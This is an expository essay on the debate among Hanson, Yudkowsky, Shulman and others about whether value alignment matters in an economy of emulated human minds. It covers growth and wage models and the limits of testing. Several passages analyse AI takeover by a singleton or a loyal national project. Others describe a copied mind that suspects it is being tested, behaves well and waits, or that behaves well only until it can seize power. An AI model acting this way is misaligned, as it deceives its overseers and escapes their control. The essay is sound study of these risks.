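# Whether value-aligned design matters in an economy run by emulated human minds

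## The question and the terms it needs

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a copy of a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the person's brain in fine detail and build a software model of it. If the model were good enough, it would think and act as that person would. Nobody has done this with a human brain. If it worked and became cheap before anyone found another way to build a machine as capable as a human worker, copies of a few people could do nearly all the world's work. A small number of economists, philosophers and AI theorists have argued since the early 1990s about what would follow.

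Much of the argument is about what those copies would want. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects such an economy to grow fast and stay competitive even if no one has solved the problem of designing a mind with the right goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was already working mainly on that problem when he debated Hanson in 2008. Carl Shulman, a researcher who held a visiting fellowship there, wrote detailed replies to Hanson on emulations. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described ways a world of emulations could go permanently wrong and supplied some of the terms used in the debate.

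### A copied mind and a designed one

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the usual definition: an emulation reproduces all the relevant properties of a system, including its internal chain of cause and effect, while a simulation reproduces only some properties. Software that emulates an old computer, for instance, reproduces its processor and memory but not the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom left open how detailed a brain emulation has to be, a question they called crucial. Because brains are noisy, they allowed that an emulation may come to behave differently from the original, provided it does what the original might have done with the same noise.

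In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes how engineers could emulate a human mind. They need a scan that shows which cells of a particular brain connect to which, and a model of how each kind of cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out. If they put these together and attached eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, you could talk to the result. It would remember being the human, so you would have to persuade it that it was the emulation.

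The procedure requires no theory of how intelligence works. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared it to porting a program to a new computer. A programmer can do that without understanding the program, so long as she understands the language in which someone wrote it. ("Upload" was his word for an emulation at the time. In 2008 he wrote "bot", and later "em".)

A de novo AI is an artificial mind that engineers build from new software or by training, without copying a human brain. Its goals come from choices its makers made, on purpose or by accident. An emulation starts with the goals the scanned person had just before the scan. If she was fond of her brother and afraid of debt, so is the copy. Copying the brain copies these goals too, so nobody has to write them or know how the brain stores them.

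Yudkowsky made the same distinction in a comment on Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), where he placed emulations in "the modified-human family" rather than the AI family. He did not mean this as pure reassurance, since the traits he listed for that family included resentment of exploitation, and smart people who seemed nice at first slowly going insane.

### What design could mean for a mind that already has values

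Value-aligned design means deliberately making an artificial mind that wants what its makers, or people generally, would endorse. Yudkowsky uses "friendliness" to mean alignment that also stays intact while the mind improves itself. The designer of an AI built from scratch has to give it goals, but an emulation already has them, so the job looks more like recruiting suitable people and then doing a good deal of quality control on their emulations. Hanson and Shulman between them mention five tools for this.

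- Choosing whom to scan. Hanson expected profit-seeking projects to choose people for their sanity as emulations and for skills that earn high wages. Shulman answered that a government would choose for loyalty too, and that a chief executive might prefer close friends and family.
- Testing the copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. A tester can push a copy until it breaks and still have the original on file.
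- Training them. A project could put thousands or millions of copies of one person through different courses of education, keep the best performers and delete the rest. A survivor becomes the template, the scanned and trained mind from which the project makes its many working copies.
- Editing them. Programmers could alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to improve it.
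- Restoring saved states. Minds change as they work. Value drift is change in what a population of minds wants, through experience, modification or selection, away from what earlier generations wanted. To prevent it, a project can delete each copy after a limited time and start a fresh one from the same file.

None of this requires a written account of human values, so the task looks much easier than achieving friendliness in Yudkowsky's sense. Shulman summarized his proposal as "careful selection, testing, and cultivation" of the early emulations.

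But the tools work just as well for bad ends. In one of his 2008 comments on Hanson's post, Shulman imagined a national project that scans only loyal experts, tests the copies' loyalty exhaustively and uses them to secure the state against any human rebellion. Those emulations would want what their makers want, and everyone else might prefer that they didn't.

### How Hanson raised the question

The 1994 essay starts from Hanson's guess, based on nine years of AI research, that designing intelligence from scratch may be one of the hardest design tasks. If so, cheap hardware and good brain models could arrive before designed intelligence does. An emulation that can earn more than it costs to run is then worth copying, and the copy needs no childhood or schooling. Lenders finance more copies, and wages fall towards the subsistence wage, which for an emulation just covers the hardware, power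 and other inputs it needs to run.

All the copies descended from one scanned person form a clan (Hanson wrote of copy "families"). The clans of a few dozen people might fill almost every job. An emulation that can no longer pay for its hardware faces eviction, meaning that someone stops it.

Hanson gave values a long section of the essay, in which they evolve and nobody designs them for the public good. Investors select minds for what those minds want, but they look for the candidates most likely to repay a loan. On the fear that emulations might seize power, he compared them with short people, who could in principle kill all the tall people tonight but don't, because they know that someone else might be next and some of their best friends are tall. He conceded that segregated groups do rebel, so he wanted emulations to live, work, lend and trade among humans under the same institutions,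 and he thought it especially unwise to treat them as property. He also told his readers to diversify their assets, but he did not tell anyone to work on the values of the first emulations.

Fourteen years later, in late 2008, Hanson asked the question directly. He and Yudkowsky were arguing on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a machine mind might improve itself so quickly that its values would determine everyone's future. Takeoff is the period in which machine minds go from roughly human ability, or human cost, to dominating the economy. "Foom" was the debate's slang for a very fast takeoff in one place.

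*Emulations Go Foom*, which Hanson posted on 22 November, describes a takeoff driven by emulations, the case he said he understood best. Dozens of groups race to make an emulation, and he could not see how the winner would lead by much more than a year. Projects begin to sell emulations once they cost well below the wages of some profession, and the world economy settles into a faster rate of growth. The leading firm becomes enormously rich but does not end up in charge. The projects check only that their emulations are sane and cooperative.

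Readers objected to the post, many of them raising slavery and war. Hanson then explained in a comment that he had written it "to explore the need for friendliness in this scenario", though the post never uses the word "friendliness". He added that the scenario assumed emulation without any other form of machine intelligence. That assumption excludes a large part of Yudkowsky's worry.

Near the end of the thread, Yudkowsky said that a sufficiently slow foom is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity. Hanson agreed and concluded that "the vast majority of fooms may be slow and not require friendliness". He said that anyone who thought a particular foom was an exception needed to give a positive argument for that claim.

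This claim about the burden of proof depends mostly on the takeoff being slow. A slow takeoff gives rivals time to catch up and courts and customers time to react. That is a fair answer to the fear of a single winner, but a much weaker one to the worry about what long competition does to the minds that compete.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that the outcome will be a catastrophe without value-aligned design is much stronger than the claim that design makes some difference to the outcome. A person can reject the first claim and accept the second, as Hanson appears to do.

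The clearest statement is in Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers about AI and robots in general. Chalmers had written that people could expect disaster if a powerful machine had the wrong values. Hanson answered that humans already keep the peace with foreigners who look, talk and act differently, through trade, contract, law and treaties. These require little more than shared expectations about how each side will behave and a language that both can translate. When commenters seemed to miss his point, he added a note that he was not claiming that the robots' values "make no difference". He objected that people who worry about values neglect better ways of keeping the peace, such as living among the newcomers and using the same institutions.

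The two claims need to be kept separate because the same evidence can settle one without settling the other. Suppose a clan of workaholics comes to dominate the labour market because a workaholic was among the first people scanned. The choice of whom to scan has then changed the future a great deal, even though nobody has died or lost a house. Conversely, a proof that humans would keep their property would rule out one kind of catastrophe but leave almost entirely open what sort of minds would fill the world.

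"Catastrophe" also needs a definition. Hanson told readers who did not want to be among the heavily copied to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", with a declining share of wealth and population. He did not present this as a disaster. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which Shulman quotes, covers anything that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under that definition, a civilisation of joyless workers could be a catastrophe even if its human investors were comfortable and did not notice. Some of the disagreement between Hanson and his critics is probably about what counts as a catastrophe, which forecasts of wages or wars would not resolve.

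### Four routes by which values could decide the outcome

One project could take control of the world. The result would be a singleton, a term Bostrom (2005) introduced in *What is a Singleton?* for a single decision-making power that can settle all major conflicts in the world and prevent threats to its own rule. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a "transcending upload", meaning an emulation enhanced until it is superintelligent. A singleton can be good or bad, but a bad one has no neighbours to overtake it or accept its refugees, so the values of whoever forms it matter a great deal.

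Shulman argued in 2008 that the first successful emulation project could get that far by copying its own researchers. In 2010 he added the idea of a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will accept their own deletion for the group's shared aims, and argued that these groups would make a singleton easier to form. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He doubted that values could stay uniform at that scale without great expense, and thought that property rights, contracts and trade would supply most of the same benefits cheaply.

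Humans could also lose their property or their lives even if no single ruler emerges. Once emulations do the work for less than a human needs to live on, humans depend on what they own and on other people's willingness to let them keep it. In a comment on *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman pointed out that the usual selfish reasons for restraint towards an outgroup, such as trading with it or taxing it, disappear when its labour is worth less than it costs to keep its members alive and its resources have better uses. He allowed that altruistic reasons would remain. Their strength would depend on what the emulations, and the people who control them, care about.

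Competition could change what the minds want, even if nobody takes anything by force. Hanson expected falling wages to select for the few people most willing to work for little, and for those who would mind eviction no more than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Shulman reports Bostrom's fear that unrestrained competition might largely eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. Careful selection at the start would matter here only if something kept the chosen values in place afterwards.

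Finally, emulations could build de novo AI. Hanson wrote in 1994 that human-level AI at a competitive price would end the era of emulations, and that he found it particularly hard to project beyond that point. The new minds would not be copied from a scanned person, so somebody would have to supply their goals, and the problem that emulation seemed to avoid would return in full. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, described emulation as "not a stable resting point" and as something that might help to build safe AI. Whether it helped would depend on how much time the emulations had to work on the problem, and on whether they still wanted what the people they were copied from had wanted.

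## How copying human minds changes wages, growth and ownership

Firms can buy more machines within months, but a skilled worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. Hanson's conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012) treated this slow supply of skilled workers as one of the main limits on growth today. A worker with a thousand machines is not much more productive than the same worker with five hundred. Emulations remove the limit because a firm can make as many copies of one trained worker as it can buy hardware to run.

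### Copying until the wage meets the cost of hardware

An example with invented numbers shows where the copying stops. Suppose the hourly wage is $40/√L, where L is the size of the labour force relative to today's. Today's worker then earns $40. The wage falls as L grows because more workers share the same land, buildings and tools. Suppose also that an emulation as skilled as a human costs $1 an hour to run.

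The first copy earns about $39 an hour more than it costs, so anyone who can borrow will make another. The wage falls to $20 when the labour force is four times today's and to $4 when it is a hundred times today's, which is still more than a new copy costs. Copying stops when the wage, 40/√L, equals a copy's hourly cost of $1. This happens at L = 1,600, when the labour force is 1,600 times today's.

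Total pay has risen fortyfold by then, since 1,600 times as many workers each earn a fortieth as much, but nearly all of it is spent on hardware. If each worker earns what they add to output, the formula also implies that the owners of the land, buildings and tools collect forty times as much as before. A human who still wants a job has to take $1 an hour, or $8 for a full day. If the cost of hardware then falls to 50 cents an hour, copying resumes until L = 6,400, and a full day's pay drops to $4.

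In the talk, Hanson called falling wages a very robust prediction and said only a draconian worldwide intervention could stop the fall. Bill Woolsey, a reader of the economics site Econlib, asked what the emulations would produce and for whom. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its workers need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. Peasant economies were similar, since most of what peasants grew went to feed peasants.

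### Hanson's growth model

Hanson had worked the idea out formally in 1998. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adapted a standard growth model to include machines that can do human work, whether or not they are emulations. Its production function is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour and M is ordinary computers. K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, 1 percent more labour gives about 0.25 percent more output. Hanson made the three exponents add up to less than 1, so that doubling every input gives less than twice the output.

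He then split labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines able to replace humans. Ordinary computers multiply labour in the production function, so having more of them makes each worker more productive and raises the wage. Machine workers add to human labour instead, which makes labour more plentiful and lowers the wage.

The price of computers determines which effect is stronger. As long as a machine worker would cost more than it could earn, investors build none, so U stays at zero and wages rise in step with output per person, as they have for a long time. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until each earns only the minimum return that makes a computer worth buying. That return is the price of the computer times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices are falling. Falling prices matter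 because a buyer who waits gets the same machine for less. If interest rates and the rate of price decline are steady, wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years if computer prices do.

The growth rate changes too. Write a for the growth of general technology, h for the growth of the human population and c for the rate at which computer prices fall. Steady growth is then

before machine workers: (a + α·h + γ·c) / (1 − β − γ)

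after machine workers: (a + (α + γ)·c) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson used what he called conservative values. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He also assumed that technology grows by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35 percent. The first formula gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, so the economy doubles every 16 years. The second gives 45 percent a year, so it doubles every 18 months.

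Part of the jump comes from the numerator, where labour's weight of 0.25 now multiplies the 35 percent rate at which a price is falling, instead of the 1.5 percent rate of population growth. The rest comes from the denominator, which shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23 because the economy can now reinvest its output in workers as well as equipment.

The result depends heavily on computer prices. If they halved every four years instead of every two, the second formula would give annual growth of about 25 percent, and a doubling time of nearly three years. That would still be unlike anything in economic history. Most of Hanson's own variations give faster growth. When he let technology improve with experience, lowering the human share of production from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth kept accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. He set this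 version aside to keep his estimates conservative. But he also assumed that new capital appears instantly and never wears out, which makes rapid growth easier than it would be in reality.

In one variation of the model, people pay extra for the status of being served by a human. If such jobs keep a share of 0.05, human wages rise with world output, and the economy doubles every 27 months rather than every 18. Hanson also replaced the single kind of labour with a range of jobs, in which machines first take those where humans have the smallest advantage. Each job a machine takes over raises the value of the jobs humans still do, so wages can rise a great deal before they fall. They could even keep rising if the human advantage in the last few jobs were large enough. That is hard to believe with emulations, since a good copy could do any job the scanned person could, except those that require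 a biological human.

### From eighteen months to one month

*The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book on an economy of emulations, assumes that the economy doubles every month. That number comes mainly from an argument about history, and the growth model doesn't produce it.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth, joined by transitions, describe the estimates well. For comparison, he included an earlier trend, growth in the size of the largest animal brains.

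| Period | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the period before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

If another transition speeds up growth by one of the same three factors, the new doubling time will be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

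This evidence is thin, as Hanson partly acknowledged. It consists of only three ratios, and the first compares an economy with the evolution of brains. For most of the period, the output figures are population estimates combined with an assumption about consumption per person. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry comes from the fitted curve, which treats the world economy as still partway through its transition. The observed doubling time was about 15 years.

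Hanson also fitted a simpler curve, the sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7). It gives a next doubling time of about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, depending on which past transition the next one resembles. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth period of this kind.

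Others have doubted the method itself. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, points out that the speed-up since the industrial revolution could come from continuous acceleration rather than a new growth mode. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that there is a trend but questions what rule of inference justifies extending it, and argues for reasoning from causes instead.

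The book's one causal clue is that engineers have built 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Hanson combined this with the historical pattern and settled on a month. But a printer is much simpler than a chip factory, and an economy of emulations would need a lot of chips.

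Hanson uses these assumptions to describe a world of trillions of emulations, most of them copies of a few hundred people. In the 2012 talk he guessed that about 80 percent of their work would be office work in virtual reality. The cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so a manager might pay to run many times faster than a human, while an emulation past its useful working life could retire cheaply at a thousandth of its former speed. Many copies would exist only long enough to do one task. In Hanson's example, a plumber starts each day by making a thousand copies of himself. Each does two hours of plumbing, then all but one end, and the one that continues remembers a life of two-hour working days.

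In Hanson's scenario, biological humans live far from the emulations' cities and get most of their income from investments. He expects the era to last only a year or two by the calendar, though fast emulations would experience thousands of years in that time.

### Caplan's objection to the doubling time

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason, reviewed the book on Econlib in June 2016 and called monthly doubling of the economy its "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks to slow growth. He thought zoning alone might be enough to prevent monthly doubling, and that even the friendliest governments regulate technologies that threaten people in power. He also expected natural resources and good locations to run short. If emulations turned out to be bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan said he would be amazed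 if emulations even doubled the growth rate.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, that the same argument would have ruled out the transitions to farming and to industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, and would delay the start of an emulation economy too, but the book is mainly about what happens after people overcome them. He added that a city or nation that removed these obstacles might quickly dominate the world, which gives somebody a strong reason to try.

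Caplan's rejoinder on Econlib improved on his first objection. He argued that an economy that doubles every month has to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". Hanson's history doesn't answer this very well, because the farming economy had centuries to deal with each new shortage, while an economy that doubles monthly would have weeks. But Caplan also made bolder claims. Even if emulations arrived, he thought one in a million a generous chance for monthly doubling, and he predicted that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists would agree. He gave no calculation for the one-in-a-million figure and cited no survey of economists.

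He went further in a summary of his views on Econlib, where he wrote that the world economy would never double in as little as a year, whatever happened with AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which part of the infrastructure no amount of technological progress could double in a year. Zoning and permits slow construction, but they don't make it impossible to double infrastructure in that time.

Hanson and Caplan disagreed less about theory than their tone suggests. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson noted that Caplan seemed to accept that standard models can predict far faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers. Caplan objected that nobody had designed those models for such a case. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* also finds that growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

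More recently, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) looked at the physical side of growth, where most of Caplan's bottlenecks are. *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, describes robot factories that build more robot factories. They expect physical growth to start later and be slower than growth in machine intelligence, but they think the amount of physical labour could eventually double in a matter of days.

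If emulations are cheap, it is reasonable to expect the economy to grow many times faster than it does today, but a doubling time of one month is little better than a guess. The main estimate in Hanson's 1998 model is a doubling every 18 months, so the model and Caplan's claim that the economy will never double in a year could both be right. But they can't both be right about whether the growth rate could rise tenfold. Courts and governments would have far more time to adjust if the economy doubled every 18 months than if it doubled every month.

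### What happens to people who own something

An economy that doubles every month grows by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096, in a year. Someone who starts with $100,000 in assets that grow as fast as the economy, and leaves it all invested, has about $410 million at the end of the year, provided that everyone honours the claim. Even $1,000 would be enough to live on, because it doubles to $2,000 in a month and the owner can spend $1,000 and keep the rest invested, month after month.

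A person with no assets gets none of this. In the wage example, that person earned $8 a day, too little for food and a place to sleep, and a day's work would buy less each time hardware got cheaper. The same growth that makes a neighbour with assets extremely rich therefore leaves this person dependent on charity or the state.

The growth rate changes how quickly the gap opens. At the 45 percent a year of Hanson's model, the $100,000 grows to about $157,000 after one year and $9 million after ten. That is still an excellent investment, but a worker who lost her job in the first month could not save enough from her wages to make it, and $1,000 would no longer support anyone.

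How well humans do as a group depends on their share of the capital. Hanson noted in the 1998 paper that human incomes could rise rapidly while wages fell if humans kept a constant fraction of the capital, which could include a claim on the machine workers' wages. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* he said that he expected the human share of income to fall slowly. Caplan thought that emulations would be slaves and own nothing, so humans would always hold all the wealth. He also objected to calling these humans marginalized, comparing them to the majority shareholders of General Motors, whom nobody pities for not assembling the cars themselves.

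The comparison applies only to people who hold shares, and neither economist's estimate of the total human share covers how evenly humans would divide it.

### Whether a newer model agrees about wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which enough computing power can replicate any human worker. The model is about artificial general intelligence rather than emulations, but machines can replace human workers just as completely. Restrepo assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit and shows that machines eventually take over all the work that is essential to growth, though some inessential work may stay with humans.

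From then on, a worker is worth at most the computing power needed to replace him. Output grows with the supply of computing power, but wages stay flat, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. These results are close to Hanson's, but Restrepo also finds that average wages end up higher than before the machines arrived.

Restrepo and Hanson disagree because they make different assumptions about what else is scarce. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, and his economy has no fixed stock of land, so each unit of computing power adds as much as the last. In the wage example, this would be like multiplying the land, buildings and tools along with the workers. The wage would stay at $40, and firms competing for hardware would raise its rent towards the wage instead of driving the wage down to $1. Hanson's model has diminishing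 returns, so each new batch of machine workers adds less.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that both patterns could occur, one after the other. While much remains to be invented, better technology may raise wages faster than extra workers lower them. Barnett doesn't think this can last, because productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, the fixed supply of land and energy starts to constrain the economy. Demand from machines raises the price of land, food becomes expensive, and a human's wage may no longer buy enough of it.

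Barnett guessed that there was about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He noted that the forecast was about wages, not welfare, because people could also live on dividends, government support or charity.

In Hanson's fast scenario, the high wages in Barnett's sequence probably wouldn't last long. Doubling every month for ten years would multiply the economy by about 10^36, so it would reach physical limits long before then. Faster growth makes the fixed supply of land matter sooner, which gives people less time to save from good wages.

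### Property and motives in the model

Hanson's model contains no theft, taxes or war. Humans prosper in it because it assumes they keep a constant fraction of the capital, and the equations don't explain why they would keep it. Hanson said in the 2012 talk that he was analysing a competitive world with little regulation because economists predict such worlds best. He offered it as a reference point and did not claim that nobody would regulate emulations or concentrate power.

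In the model, only people who consume, invest or choose their working hours have preferences. Investors add machine workers whenever doing so is profitable, and they must recover their money from the machines' wages. Hanson mentions that the machines could either be independent and repay their debts or be owned by somebody. The equations are identical in both cases, so growth in the model is the same whether the machines are free workers with loans or slaves.

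In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson later listed low wages and fast growth among the results that hardly depend on the emulations' personalities, at least within the normal human range. He is probably right about wages, because if most scanned people refused to work for the price of their hardware, copies of the few who agreed could fill the jobs. But the model gives the same growth rate whether the workers are contented volunteers or are waiting for a chance to take the owners' shares, so its results can't show that what the workers want is harmless.

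## How far human origin already supplies human values

The most direct reason to expect emulated workers to be harmless is that they began as people. In her talk, Salamon said emulations are better known than AI built from scratch because "they have our values". Values vary starkly even among animals, she said, and the range of values a mind could have seems much larger. She added that most of the large-scale changes a very intelligent machine could make to the world would kill us, so its designers would have little room for error.

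If emulations keep the values of the people scanned, then scanning achieves the hardest part of alignment. A rushed project would also have less opportunity to neglect those values, because a scan too poor to preserve a person's motives would often be too poor to produce a worker anyone would pay for. But some brain injuries change a person's character while sparing speech and memory, and a faulty copy might have similar damage.

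Salamon said only that emulations would "maybe" care about us, and she showed a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate the downside of human values. Her description also fits an emulation best on the day of the scan, because a project would start changing the copy almost immediately to save money.

### Cheaper emulations and upgraded ones

Yudkowsky did not at first think a population of emulations would be very new. In *Life's Story Continues*, posted the day before Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished most innovations from the rare few that speed up the search for more innovations, as sexual reproduction did in evolution. He was going to answer Hanson that emulations lacked this feedback, since they were "just people in silicon instead of carbon", but he changed his answer because of what Hanson expected the engineers to do.

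Hanson thought that the leading project's main task would be to make its emulation cheaper. The engineers would try many shortcuts in the software, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. They would easily cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, but further savings would quickly get harder to find. A few insights might save a great deal, but most of the gain would come from many small improvements.

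Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save that much without understanding the brain well enough to write an AI from scratch. He wrote that saying you can make an emulated bird hundreds or thousands of times more efficient without knowing how it works is a much stronger claim than saying you can emulate a whole bird. He added that any technology that could do this to emulations without driving them insane "is powerful enough to upgrade the uploads".

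To remove detail safely, engineers would have to know which details thinking depends on, and they would then also have a good idea where to intervene to improve it. In a later post, Yudkowsky added that someone was bound to try altering emulations to make them more intelligent, and that those emulations would then alter themselves further. He complained that Hanson's economic models treated minds as closed boxes, while his own argument was about what happens when somebody changes the designs and leaves "the tiny human dot" in the space of possible minds. After such changes, you can't infer much about what a mind wants from the fact that it started out human.

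Hanson replied that he was measuring the savings relative to a first emulation, which would probably contain far more detail than it needed. For comparison, software that imitated an old computer by tracking every transistor would run extremely slowly. A programmer could rewrite it to reproduce only the effect of each instruction, without knowing whether the old machine was playing chess or doing the payroll, and it might run thousands of times faster. Similarly, a brain emulation's model of the chemistry inside each cell could be replaced with a simpler model that sends the same signals.

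This is a good reply, but it works only until the engineers run out of needless detail to remove. To save more after that, they have to change which signals the cells send, and then Yudkowsky's argument applies. How soon they reach that point depends on how the first emulation was made. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists as a research topic whether the first emulation would be a low-level copy, made with little understanding of how the brain computes, or would rely heavily on advanced neuroscience. The makers of a low-level copy would have plenty of detail to strip out and would not know how to do much else to it. A team that relied on neuroscience would reach the limit sooner, because it would have less to strip out and would already know a good deal about altering minds.

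People could upgrade emulated brains even without fully understanding how they work. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that it's hard to improve any one part. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and a project could do the same and copy whatever worked. She warned that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast".

Even the savings Hanson had in mind could change what an emulation wants, because his project checks only that it is sane and cooperative. Suppose the scanned woman was fond of her brother. A copy that no longer cared about him could still be sane, and an employer might prefer her because she would never ask for time off to visit him. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers make a thousand small changes, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of altering some motive in a way the check misses. The chance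 that no motive is altered undetected is then 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent.

A careful project could do better. Shulman described one that has earlier versions of the minds test how each change affects their successors' values, and that goes back to a saved copy if the tests reveal a problem. The woman's earlier copy would probably notice that her successor had stopped asking about her brother, but she might miss a change that showed only in situations neither had met.

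Yudkowsky also objected that trial and error on minds would involve torture and murder. Hanson answered that experimenting on a willing emulation, or on oneself, was not obviously unethical. But a bad edit could change whether the subject is willing.

### What tests could find out

About two weeks later, in *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, Hanson distinguished two worries about friendliness. Project friendliness is about how the winners of a race to build new minds treat the losers, while product friendliness is about whether the new minds cooperate with their creators or rebel.

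For the first problem, he suggested that rival projects share information or buy shares in each other. He took the idea from the board game Imperial, in which players are bankers who can buy control of a nation that threatens theirs instead of fighting it. He thought projects already had fairly strong reasons to prevent rebellion, and that the most likely cause of failure was poor judgement by people who believed they had their creatures under control. He asked which problem Yudkowsky meant, and Yudkowsky chose product friendliness "without the tiniest trace of hesitation".

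With emulations, success at product friendliness can make project friendliness worse. Shulman imagined a national project that scans only loyal experts. Its emulations would never rebel, and that loyalty would make them dangerous to everyone outside the project.

Hanson added that the main danger came from the most overconfident project leaders. If every project took the problem seriously, they would all isolate their creatures, test the creatures' values and slow development enough to keep track of it. Prediction markets might do more to spread that caution than an advertised technical solution would.

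Yudkowsky answered that these precautions would not work. He dismissed testing because the context is "not i.i.d.", meaning not independent and identically distributed. A pollster can learn about a million voters from a random thousand of them, but not from a thousand people in another country. Similarly, tests on a weak, supervised mind may not show what it will do once it is much smarter than its testers.

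He also wanted a mind to be able to make a billion changes to itself without altering its final goals, and those goals had to be exactly right. Testing can hardly show that the goals would survive so many changes. If each change had a one in a million chance of corrupting the goals, a billion changes would corrupt them about a thousand times. The risk per change would have to be well below one in a billion, and confirming a rate that low would take billions of trials without a failure. Yudkowsky therefore saw friendliness as a mathematical problem that nobody yet knew how to solve.

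Hanson asked why we would learn "nothing useful" about creatures' later values by testing them as they passed through near-human levels. This is a fair question, because a test can be useful without proving that a mind is safe. He also fairly asked why it wouldn't be enough to convince other people that the problem was hard, since they would then work on it too and hold back until they had a solution.

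Much of Yudkowsky's answer does not apply to an unedited emulation, which learns from experience but doesn't redesign itself a billion times. It also doesn't need exactly the right goals to be a tolerable neighbour, since people with all sorts of flawed goals already live side by side. If it starts to upgrade itself, both concerns apply again, and they are harder to address because the brain is so tangled. The designer of an AI built from scratch can at least hope to keep its goals in a separate part of the program and protect them there, but nobody knows of any such part in a brain.

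Emulations would face unfamiliar conditions from the start. A woman who is scanned has never thought a thousand times faster than her neighbours or worked in an office staffed by copies of herself. Her friends know how she behaved in her old life, and psychologists know a lot about people in general, which is far more than anyone would know about a new kind of mind. But all of this knowledge is about people who had bodies and lived among others who could stop them.

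In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this last difficulty in AI systems made by machine learning. A system may behave well in situations where it could not get away with seizing power, and developers then have to predict what it will do where it could. He compares part of the problem to the saying that power corrupts. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, and suggests that developers might increase a system's intelligence only while it has no way to do serious harm, then test it extensively at its new level before they trust it with more. Hanson suggested something similar in 2008.

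In some ways, a copied brain would be easier to test like this. A tester could start the same file a thousand times, and since no run would remember the others, the copy couldn't learn from one test how to pass the next. If emulations worked mostly in virtual reality, the tester could also stage a world in which the copy seemed to have a real chance of taking control. But the woman would probably have heard of such tests before her scan. If her copy were ambitious and suspected a test, it could behave well and wait.

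### Why differences between people matter

Carlsmith asked in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) whether human values are safe even by human standards. If small errors in an AI's values would ruin the future, it is not obvious why the differences between people's values wouldn't ruin it too.

The worry about small errors comes from Yudkowsky, who holds that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by human morals inherited in detail. He calls value fragile because leaving out one part of it could be enough to produce such a future. Without boredom, for instance, the future might consist of a single excellent experience repeated forever. Two sets of values can recommend the same acts in everyday life and very different ones at the extremes. Carlsmith illustrates this with the writer Scott Alexander's image of train lines that share a track across a city and then end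 in different places. A mind with enough power over the universe would reach those extremes.

Carlsmith thinks this reasoning also applies to humans. Some of his friends would accept the endlessly repeated experience, or a life of pleasant illusions. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian, who mainly wants to prevent suffering, might think alike and belong to the same circle of bloggers, but given unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. Many people also care mostly about themselves and their own families, so they want different people to benefit.

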